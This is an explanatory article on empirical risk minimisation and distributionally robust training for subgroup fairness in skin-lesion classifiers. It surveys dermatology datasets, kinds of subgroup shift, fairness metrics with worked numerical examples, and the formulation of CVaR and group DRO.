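# Empirical risk minimisation and distributionally robust training for subgroup fairness in medical imaging

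## Skin-image classifiers, patient subgroups and how they shift

A skin-image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture of skin and returns a diagnosis or a score for one. Much of the research concerns skin cancer, especially melanoma, its deadliest form, and researchers hope these programs can help doctors who are not skin specialists decide which patients to refer. Developers usually train them by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the network to minimise its average error over a collection of labelled images. The average error can be small even if the errors for a few patients are large. If one training image in 25 shows very dark skin, a network can do badly on all of those images with little effect on the average.

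Patients who share an attribute such as skin type, age or sex form a subgroup. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods that minimise the error on the worst mix of patients from a chosen set of mixes, which is often the error on the worst-off subgroup. Whether DRO gives those patients better diagnoses than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) depends heavily on the training images, the test patients and the metric used.

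### From a photograph to a score

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) trained a network that was typical of its time. They took a network already trained to recognise everyday objects and retrained about 1.1 million of its 135 million weights on photographs of skin. They resized each photograph and cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network combines those numbers through successive layers, and the last layer holds a score for each of 114 candidate diagnoses, scaled so that the scores add up to 1.

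Fairness studies mostly set an easier task. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods on ten medical imaging datasets, reduces every problem to two classes, so for skin images the network returns a single score for "malignant". Someone then picks a threshold, and the program flags every patient who scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, without changing the network. The score comes from the image alone. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, points out that this leaves out a lot, including how fast the lesion has changed and whether the patient's family has had skin cancer.

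The images come in two main kinds. A dermoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that the doctor holds against or just above the skin, often with gel or polarised light to cut surface glare. It shows structures that the naked eye misses. For example, a white central patch ringed by fine lines suggests a dermatofibroma (a harmless nodule), and red or purple clods suggest a cluster of blood vessels. A clinical photograph is taken with an ordinary camera under the room's lighting and shows a good deal of surrounding skin. The two kinds look so different that a network trained on one has learned little about the other.

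### What the datasets contain

HAM10000 is the standard dermoscopic training set. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes its 10,015 images, collected over twenty years from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Two thirds of the images (6,705) show ordinary moles, 1,113 show melanoma, 1,099 benign keratoses and 514 basal cell carcinoma, and the rest fall into three rarer categories. Pathologists had examined tissue for 53.3% of the images; the other diagnoses are based on follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy of living skin. Some lesions appear several times at different magnifications, so splitting the images at random can put the same lesion in both the training and test sets.

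HAM10000 has no skin-type labels, so studies of its subgroups use age and sex. In Zong and colleagues' version, 16.8% of the images of men and 11.7% of those of women are labelled malignant, and the rate rises from 0.4% in the youngest age band to 32.1% in the oldest. Oddly, their definition of "malignant" excludes basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer. A network that classified all 514 images of it as benign would be scored as correct on every one.

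The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the public archive that includes HAM10000. When Tschandl and colleagues described the archive in early 2018, it held 13,786 dermoscopic images, nearly all of moles or melanomas. It has since grown far larger and now includes images that are not dermoscopic. The dataset for ISIC's 2024 challenge alone has about 401,000 images, which are small crops from whole-body photographs. Images of darker skin are scarce throughout, as the 2026 review also notes, but missing skin-tone labels have made it hard to say how scarce.

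In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged 29 public datasets, including ISIC and HAM10000, into 1,135,082 distinct images and estimated that 5.8% show Fitzpatrick skin types V or VI. They compare this with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun, runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). A model predicted almost all of these skin types because hardly any of the images came with a label. Most of the model's errors on held-out datasets were between neighbouring types, so such errors could shift the 5.8% somewhat but could not close the gap of nearly 40 points.

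Fitzpatrick17k was the first large dataset to carry skin-type labels for nearly every image. Groh and colleagues took 16,577 clinical photographs from two online atlases and had annotators judge the skin type from the picture. About 73% show inflammatory and other conditions that are not growths of any kind; 2,263 show malignant lesions. No biopsy is known to stand behind the diagnoses, and the skin types are open to doubt as well: *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) cites an audit that found inconsistent labels and so many near-duplicates that only 11,394 images survive their removal. The benchmark version of Zong and colleagues drops the 565 images with no recognisable skin type and leaves this composition:

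| Skin type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 18.4% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 17.4% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Malignant within type | 15.4% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Multiplying out the last column gives roughly 61 malignant images of type VI in the whole dataset. Zong and colleagues set aside a random tenth for testing, so a typical test set holds about six.

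Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is much smaller and more carefully assembled. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) selected 656 clinical photographs from Stanford's clinics, mostly smartphone pictures taken from about six inches away. A pathologist had examined every lesion. They started with patients of skin types V and VI, and for each lesion looked for one with the same diagnosis in a patient of type I or II, of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three years. This produced 208 images of types I–II (49 malignant) and 207 of types V–VI (48 malignant), which can be compared directly. Three classifiers of the time all did worse on types V–VI. The 241 images of types III–IV (74 malignant) were also found in the search but were not matched. Some papers give 25 images for this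 middle group, a figure from *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), which described a first version of the dataset with 440 images.

Every lesion in the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset was biopsied, so even the benign ones had worried a doctor, and moles that looked clearly harmless are missing. This makes DDI harder to classify than a random sample of patients, for both light and dark skin.

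Newer datasets fill some of the gaps. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* has 4,879 dermoscopic images with readings from a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly. The images come from just 64 patients, recruited equally across the six Fitzpatrick types, so the dataset is better suited to studying skin-tone measurement than diagnosis. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to train a network that estimates skin tone, so that auditors can examine dermoscopic collections that lack skin-tone labels. ISIC's *MILK10k* pairs a clinical close-up with a dermoscopic image for each of 5,240 lesions and grades skin tone on its own six-level scale, from very dark (0) to very light (5), the reverse of Fitzpatrick's order.

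*DermaCon-IN*, published in 2025, adds 5,450 clinical images of 2,993 outpatients in South India. Gröger and colleagues count about 85% of the images as showing infections, inflammation or pigment disorders. The PASSION dataset from sub-Saharan Africa (2024) likewise concentrates on eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo. These collections are valuable, but they do little for cancer detection on dark skin. Pooling them with other datasets also creates a new problem, because the images of light skin tend to be dermatoscope images of tumours, while those of dark skin tend to be phone photographs of rashes.

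### Four ways the mix can shift

A subgroup shift is a change between training and use in how common the subgroups are, or in how they relate to the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give the idea a precise form. They treat the training data as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g,$$

where $P_g$ describes the patients in subgroup $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is that subgroup's share. In use the same $P_g$ return with different shares $\beta_g$. The notation carries a strong assumption, namely that patients within a subgroup look the same in both places. A hospital that buys a new camera has changed $P_g$ itself, and no reshuffling of the shares describes that.

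Next they divide what an image shows into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the disease, and attributes $a$, which do not: skin tone, say, or a ruler at the edge of the frame. For a diagnosis $y$, Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor, the evidence in the lesion itself, is stable. Shifts come from changes in the other two factors, which are the evidence in the attribute and how common the diagnosis is. Yang and colleagues tested methods on chest X-rays and other non-skin data, but their four basic kinds of shift apply easily to skin images.

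A *spurious correlation* is a link between an attribute and the diagnosis that holds in training but not in use. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion, and Zong and colleagues cite evidence that a network can learn to use the ink as a cue. Suppose the training images show 100 melanomas and 900 moles, with ink beside 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the moles. Melanomas make up 47% of the inked lesions but 10% of all lesions, so ink multiplies the probability of melanoma by 4.7. This multiplier is the second factor in the formula if the lesion's own appearance is ignored. At a clinic where doctors mark a fifth of all lesions regardless of appearance, ink carries no information about the diagnosis, but the network still raises its score whenever ink is present. The danger is in melanomas without ink, which the network may score too low and miss.

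*Attribute imbalance* occurs when an attribute is much rarer in training than in use, as skin type VI is in Fitzpatrick17k, without any misleading link between the attribute and the label. The network becomes less confident on patients who have the rare attribute. Groh and colleagues counted 3.6 times as many images of the two lightest skin types as of the two darkest, while a clinic in West Africa would see close to the opposite ratio.

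*Class imbalance* means that some diagnoses have far more images than others. HAM10000 has 58 images of moles for every one of a dermatofibroma, which pushes a network trained on it towards predicting "mole" when an image is ambiguous. The mix of diagnoses also varies widely between sources within HAM10000. Melanomas make up 15% of the images from the Queensland practice but 0.6% of those in one Vienna series, which came from a system for monitoring people with many moles. A network tuned to the melanoma rate in one of these sources would misjudge how likely melanoma is in the other.

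The last kind, which Yang and colleagues call *attribute generalisation*, concerns subgroups that are absent from the training data. In Fitzpatrick17k, 25 of the 114 conditions have no image of type VI skin. In 2021, Groh and colleagues trained a network on types I and II only and tested it on the other types. It named the right condition out of 114 for 15.9% of type III images, 14.2% of type IV, 10.1% of type V and 9.0% of type VI. When they trained a network only on types V and VI, its accuracy fell from 12.9% on type IV to 4.4% on type I. These accuracies are low by later standards, and the second network was trained on far fewer images, but both networks were less accurate on skin types further from those in their training set.

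All four definitions take the list of diagnoses as fixed, so they don't cover diagnoses that are missing from training. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the algorithms in ISIC's 2019 challenge had particular trouble with such diagnoses.

Yang and colleagues stress that real datasets usually combine several kinds of shift. In Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin is rare, malignancy is rare, and malignancy is even rarer among the dark-skinned images, so a network could learn the rule that dark skin means a harmless lesion. Zong and colleagues list two other sources of difference between subgroups, which would remain even if the training set were perfectly balanced. Diagnosis labels can be wrong more often for one subgroup, and lesions can be harder to see, since redness and dark pigment stand out less against dark skin.

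### Scoring a classifier by subgroup

Take ten invented patients, five with light skin and five with dark, and two classifiers that score each of them for cancer.

| Patient | Skin | Cancer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | light | yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | light | no | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | light | no | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | light | no | 0.10 | 0.15 |
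| 6 | dark | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | dark | yes | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 8 | dark | no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | dark | no | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | dark | no | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. At a threshold of 0.5, Model A flags both light-skinned patients with cancer and one of the two dark-skinned patients with cancer, so its sensitivities are 1.00 and 0.50. Model B flags one of the two patients with cancer in each subgroup, so its sensitivity is 0.50 for both. Neither model flags a healthy patient.

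AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compute it for the dark-skinned patients under Model A, pair each of the two cancers with each of the three healthy patients. Patient 6 outscores all three. Patient 7, at 0.30, outscores patients 9 and 10 and loses to patient 8. That is five wins in six pairs, or 0.83. The other values follow in the same way:

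| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all ten patients | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| AUC, light skin | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AUC, dark skin | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Worst-group AUC | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| AUC gap | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Worst-group performance is the model's score on the subgroup where it does worst, and the performance gap is the difference between that score and its score on the best-served subgroup. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 meta-analysis, estimated that AUC was on average 0.07 lower for darker skin.

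Sensitivity can fall without any change in AUC. If Model A's scores for dark-skinned patients were all halved, their order would stay the same and so would the AUC of 0.83. But at the same threshold, the model would miss both cancers in this group. A study that reports only AUC within each subgroup would not show this failure.

Which of the two models is fairer? By max-min fairness it is the one with the better worst-group performance, so Model A wins, 0.83 to 0.67. In the notation of Zong and colleagues, with $U_s(h)$ for the performance of model $h$ on subgroup $s$, model $h_1$ is fairer than $h_2$ if

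$$\min_s U_s(h_1) > \min_s U_s(h_2).$$

Parity, also called group fairness, favours the model with the smaller performance gap. Here that is Model B, whose gap is zero.

Model B narrows the gap by doing worse for every subgroup, and this pattern is not specific to these ten patients. The best subgroup's score equals the worst subgroup's score plus the gap, so a model with a lower worst score and a smaller gap must also have a lower best score. This is true of the model with better parity whenever the two standards rank a pair of models in opposite order. If there are only two subgroups and the same one scores worst under both models, both subgroups do worse under the model with better parity. Philosophers call this levelling down. Zong and colleagues cite 2022 work by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that large image networks typically reach parity this way, by getting worse at the group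 they had served best.

The result is less clear-cut for sensitivity, because both models have a worst-group sensitivity of 0.50 and so tie under max-min fairness. Model B again ranks higher on parity, although it misses two cancers and Model A misses only one.

Zong and colleagues recommend max-min fairness for diagnosis, where a better result for one patient doesn't make another's worse, and parity for allocating scarce resources such as intensive-care beds. The recommendation is sensible, but many skin classifiers are used for both purposes. When a classifier's scores decide who gets a limited number of specialist appointments, making it more sensitive for light-skinned patients can lengthen the wait for everyone else.

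## Why minimising average error can underserve small groups

ERM starts from a loss function $L$, which measures how far the network's output for one image is from the right answer. If the image shows a melanoma, the loss is close to zero when the network gives melanoma a high score, and it grows as that score falls. Training then searches for the function $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images. In the notation of Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, this average is

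$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its diagnosis. A clinic would rather have the smallest average loss over its future patients, but nobody can compute that in advance, so the training average has to stand in for it. It is a good substitute only if the future patients come from the same population as the training images.

Every image counts equally in this formula. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, warn that such equal treatment can lead to large differences in performance between subgroups. To see how, sort the images by subgroup. If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the images and $\hat R_g(f)$ is the average loss within it, then

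$$\hat R(f) = \sum_g \alpha_g \hat R_g(f).$$

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) also start from the fact that a subgroup's loss affects the population's total loss only in proportion to the subgroup's share of the population.

In the benchmark version of Fitzpatrick17k, 4.0% of the 16,012 images show type VI skin. A change to the network that cut the error rate on type VI by 15 percentage points, say from 40% to 25%, would correct about 95 diagnoses and lower the average error by 0.6 points. Types I to IV make up 86.5% of the images, so a change that cut their error rate by 0.7 points would correct about 97 diagnoses and lower the average slightly more. If only one of these changes were possible, and the loss fell in proportion to the error rate, ERM would favour the one for lighter skin.

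The formula does not imply that a network can make only one of the two changes. Whether it can make both depends on why type VI has the higher error.

### Where a gap comes from

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each subgroup's error into three parts. The main prediction for an image is the majority vote of many networks of the same kind, each trained on a fresh random sample from the same population. The optimal prediction is the most probable diagnosis given everything the image shows.

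- *Noise* is how often the optimal prediction is wrong, because lesions that look identical can have different diagnoses.
- *Bias* is 1 if the majority vote differs from the optimal prediction and 0 if it agrees.
- *Variance* is the share of networks that disagree with the majority vote.

Suppose 90% of lesions with a particular appearance are benign. The optimal prediction is then "benign", and the noise is 10%. If eight in ten of the trained networks predict "benign", the bias is 0 and the variance is 20%. A network picked at random is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 26\%$, which is 16 percentage points above the 10% minimum.

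Averaged over the patients in subgroup $a$, the three parts add up to the subgroup's expected error, $\bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a$. The expected gap between two subgroups is therefore

$$\left| (\bar N_0 - \bar N_1) + (\bar B_0 - \bar B_1) + (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1) \right|.$$

The bars hide some weights, which are needed because an unstable network is sometimes right by luck. In the example, noise contributes 6 points and variance 20. If the majority vote is wrong, variance reduces the error, since the networks that disagree with the vote are right. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same three-way split for deep image classifiers.

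**The model is too limited.** A difference in bias means that no single setting of the model fits both subgroups well. For example, a straight-line rule may separate ill from healthy patients among the young or among the old, but not both. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict smoking in the UK Biobank health study, using 90,000 people of one age range and testing on another. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the test population helped a simple linear model but hurt a more flexible one, although the flexible model beat the linear one with or without the age shift. In a simulated example, they attribute the difference to the flexible model having already learned the right rule for young and old, so the weights only added variance.

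A flexible model with ample data in every group need not trade one group's accuracy against another's. Each group's term in the weighted sum has its own minimum, and a model that reaches all of these minima at once also minimises the sum, whether skin type VI has a weight of 4% or 40%. This is possible only if the best answer for an image is the same in every subgroup, or if the image shows which subgroup the patient belongs to. Skin tone is visible, so a network can in effect learn one rule for light skin and another for dark. Age may be harder to see. If two lesions look alike but the older patient's is more likely to be cancer, the model must give both the same score, and ERM sets that score mostly by the more common age group.

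**There are too few examples.** Large networks have plenty of flexibility, but they often have few images of dark skin to learn from, which shows up as variance. Rolf and colleagues model the loss of subgroup $g$ as

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p_g} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q_g} + \delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ counts the subgroup's own training examples and $n$ counts everyone's. The first term is the part that only the subgroup's own examples can reduce, the second is the part that any example reduces, and $\delta_g$ is a floor.

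Rolf and colleagues fitted this curve to dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, divided into patients under 55 and those 55 or over, with 1 minus AUC as the loss. For the older patients only the first term mattered, with an exponent $p_g$ of 0.20. Doubling the number of their images would cut the loss by 13%, and halving the loss would take 32 times as many. Images of younger patients barely reduced the loss for older ones, although younger patients did benefit from the pooled data. Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the individual estimates literally, because quite different values fit the data about equally well. Still, if the loss for dark skin followed a similar curve, adding a few hundred images of dark skin to Fitzpatrick17k would bring only a modest improvement.

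Their model implies that, if subgroups differ only in how common they are, small subgroups should make up a larger share of the training set than of the population to give the lowest *average* loss over that population. For a subgroup that makes up 4% of patients, the best share of the training set is about 7% if the exponent is 0.2 and about 11% if it is 0.5. So even a developer who cared only about the average would have a reason to seek out extra images of rare skin types.

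Small groups are not always badly served, however. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 70.8%. In a separate test on census data, a model missed high earners at different rates for men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Trading accuracy for fairness would have been premature there, because more data could improve both.

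**The network relies on a spurious correlation.** This cause falls outside the decomposition, which assumes that training examples and future patients come from the same population. In the earlier example, ink drawn beside suspicious lesions did predict melanoma in the training images. A network that used the ink could lower its average loss, and a larger sample from the same clinics would show the same link. The melanomas without ink were 20 images in 1,000, so missing them added little to the average. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, whose false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test because it had learned to associate surgical markings with melanoma. The remedy is to collect images in which the link does not hold, remove the cue, or give more weight to the exceptions, as some robust methods do.

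**One group has harder cases or noisier labels.** When a dermatologist checked 504 images from Fitzpatrick17k for Groh and colleagues, 69.0% clearly showed the condition on the label and 3.4% had the wrong label. Most of the others were ambiguous to some degree. These overall rates do not show whether one skin type is affected more than others. However, Zong and colleagues cite a study in which a radiologist relabelled chest X-rays and found far more label errors in some subgroups than in others.

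Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two subgroups, then without extra information a model can close the expected gap only by adding bias or variance. That can mean performing worse on the better-served subgroup. Collecting better information is more attractive, and for skin lesions this could mean adding a dermoscopic image to an ordinary photograph or confirming more of the training labels by biopsy. Giving more weight to a noisy subgroup also gives more weight to its wrong labels.

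### When badly served users leave

So far the subgroups' shares have been fixed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, let them change. In their model, a company retrains its system on the data of its current users, and people who get poor results are more likely to quit. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$ and suffers an average loss of $R_k$, its size in the next round is

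$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. A group that shrinks has less weight in the next round of training, so its loss can rise again.

In one of their examples, the users in one group all have the value 1, those in the other all have −1, and the system must choose a single number for everyone. Each user's loss is the squared distance between their value and that number, and the fraction of users who stay each round is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. When the groups are the same size, ERM gives 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% stay. If 100 new users join each group every round, both groups hold steady at 158 users.

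Suppose chance shifts the split to 51% and 49%, or 161.4 and 155.0 users. ERM moves the number to 0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, and after one round the sizes are 161.8 and 154.8. The difference in size has grown by about a tenth, and it keeps growing until the announced number reaches one group's value. Both groups started out equally large and equally well served, so the loop does not need an initial minority.

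Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a badly served group is shrinking. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that accuracy may even improve as this happens. If a system is right 90% of the time for a large group and 60% for a small one, its overall accuracy rises from 84% to 88.5% as the small group falls from 20% of users to 5%.

The evidence that people behave like this is limited. Hashimoto and colleagues had crowd workers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using different autocomplete systems, and collected 1,000 responses on whether the worker would keep using the system. They then put these answers into their equations, but did not track whether anyone actually left over time.

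Patients fit the model less well than autocomplete users do. A patient may not find out for months that the program missed their melanoma, and the clinic usually chose the program. The main skin datasets also come from atlases and clinics, not from the users of a classifier. The closest match would be a phone app that people choose themselves and that its developer retrains on their photographs.

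A different feedback loop seems more plausible in a clinic. If nobody takes a biopsy because the score is low, a missed cancer could enter the next training set labelled as benign, or not enter it at all. The labels for that subgroup would then get worse even though the patient hasn't left. Hashimoto and colleagues' equations cannot represent this because they hold each group's distribution fixed and change only its share of the population.

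### Does skin tone predict performance?

The 2021 experiment by Groh and colleagues is the most direct test of the training mix. The table compares the two networks described earlier, trained on types I–II and on types V–VI, with one trained on types III–IV and one trained on a random selection of all types. Each score is the percentage of images whose condition the network identified correctly.

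| Trained on types | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |
| All (random split) | 12,751 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |

The type V column is the most informative. Accuracy on type V was 10.1% after training on types I–II and 21.1% after training on types III–IV, even though the second training set was smaller. The test images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the change. Accuracy on type VI also rose, from 9.0% to 12.1%. Some of the improvement may come from the diseases rather than the skin, since the mix of conditions differs between skin types. Groh and colleagues sampled rare conditions more often during training, but that does not add new images of them. Even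 so, the result is good evidence that the images used to train a network affect which groups it classifies accurately.

On the random split, a skin type's share of the images was a poor predictor of its accuracy. Type V had the highest accuracy with about a tenth of the images, while type I did about as badly as type VI despite being more than four times as common. The type VI score is based on roughly 150 test images, so chance alone could easily move it by 3 percentage points either way. The most likely reason for type V's high accuracy is that the conditions photographed on type V skin happened to be easier to recognise.

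The hardest skin type also varies among newer models. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested several models that process both images and text on the ten most common conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. Two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, scored lowest on type VI, with 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. SkinGPT-R1, a dermatology model designed for fairness, scored lowest on type I, with 41.4%. Image difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine which skin type has the lowest score.

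In an earlier study, *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues looked for a steady trend in accuracy across skin tones. They estimated skin tone from the healthy skin in each picture using the individual typology angle, which combines lightness and yellowness into a single value in degrees. Skin with an angle above 55° counts as very light, and skin at 10° or below counts as dark. They trained one network on the 10,015 dermoscopic images of ISIC's 2018 challenge and another on 4,467 clinical photographs of 136 diseases, then compared accuracy across eight bands of skin tone.

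On the dermoscopic images, the slope was zero to three decimal places, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. On the photographs it was −0.002, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.001. Kinyanjui and colleagues report no particular trend in either dataset, but the interval for the photographs excludes zero. Between 55° and 10°, that slope amounts to about 9 percentage points in favour of darker skin. This is weak evidence because most of the images in both datasets show light skin and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. A study with so few dark-skinned patients could easily miss the kind of drop that Groh and colleagues produced by leaving such patients out of training.

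Some diagnostic systems use a network to outline the lesion before diagnosis. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, running three networks on HAM10000 and ISIC's 2017 dataset. The correlation between a patient's overall skin tone and the quality of the outline was below 0.2 on most measures.

The contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, measured by comparing the full spread of colour values in each, mattered more. On HAM10000, contrast had a correlation of about 0.65 with the share of pixels that the network labelled correctly, but only 0.24 to 0.30 with the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. For melanomas alone, the correlation with correct pixels was 0.67 or 0.68. A pale lesion on pale skin can therefore be hard to outline too, and sorting patients by skin type would not identify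 it.

Paxton and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions about darker skin, because most of their images show skin types I and II. Their data do not show whether low contrast is the main reason lesions are harder to outline on dark skin. They also did not test whether a poorer outline leads to a wrong diagnosis.

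## How distributionally robust training works

ERM weights each subgroup by its share of the training images, whereas DRO allows for the possibility that future patients will come in a different mix. The developer chooses an uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$, which holds all the distributions that those patients might follow, and training looks for the network that does best under the worst of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the problem as

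$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on an image $x$ with diagnosis $y$, and $\sup$ picks the highest average loss that any distribution in the set can produce.

The formula scores each network by its average loss on the distribution in $\mathcal Q$ where that loss is highest, then chooses the network with the lowest score. If $\mathcal Q$ holds only the training distribution, this is ERM. A larger set protects against more kinds of change, but it can make the network perform worse for real patients because training also guards against distributions that don't occur in practice.

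### Choosing the uncertainty set

Much of the DRO literature uses a ball, the set of all distributions within a fixed distance of the training data. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, weighted by how far it moves. A ball needs no subgroup labels. A very small ball has little effect beyond discouraging overfitting. A large one includes distributions with patients no clinic would see, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that the resulting models can be too pessimistic.

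A ball around the whole dataset can also fail to protect small groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict income from census data and measured their accuracy on six groups defined by race and income. The network trained with a Wasserstein ball had 3% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 8% for ERM. They attribute this to the majority still dominating a ball drawn around the whole dataset.

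CVaR DRO uses a simpler set, which contains every subpopulation that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. The ten invented patients from earlier and Model A's scores for them can illustrate this. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a patient with cancer and a score of 0.90 has a loss of $-\ln 0.90 = 0.11$.

| Patient | Skin | Cancer | Score | Loss |
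|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | light | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | light | no | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | light | no | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 5 | light | no | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 6 | dark | yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 7 | dark | yes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 8 | dark | no | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 9 | dark | no | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | dark | no | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The average loss, which ERM minimises, is 0.41. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR DRO minimises the average over the worst fifth, patients 7 and 3, which is 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it averages the five highest losses and gets 0.64, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the same as ERM. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the objective for $n$ examples as

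$$\sup_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The upper limit on each weight $q_i$ keeps any one patient from getting all the weight. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, the limit is 0.5, so patients 7 and 3 each get half.

CVaR DRO is attractive because its value is an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, even if nobody has identified that subgroup. The two dark-skinned patients with cancer make up a fifth of the ten patients, and their average loss of 0.78 is below the bound of 0.90. However, half of the weight goes to patient 3, who has light skin and no cancer, so some of the training effort goes to an ambiguous but harmless lesion.

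Group DRO uses subgroup labels to build a more targeted set. It contains every mixture of the known subgroups,

$$\mathcal Q = \Big\{ \sum_{g} q_g P_g \ :\ q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\},$$

where $P_g$ again describes the patients in subgroup $g$. The shares $q_g$ can take any values, but the patients within each subgroup stay the same.

The worst mixture always consists of a single subgroup. In the table, the average loss is 0.32 for light skin and 0.49 for dark skin. If dark-skinned patients make up a share $q$ of the mixture, its loss is $0.32 + 0.17q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The same holds for any number of subgroups, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values it averages. If two subgroups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of those two is equally bad, and putting all the weight on either one still gives the maximum. The search over infinitely many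 mixtures therefore reduces to

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta),$$

where $R_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in subgroup $g$. Subgroup size has dropped out of the objective, so a skin type with 4% of the images counts as much as one with 40%.

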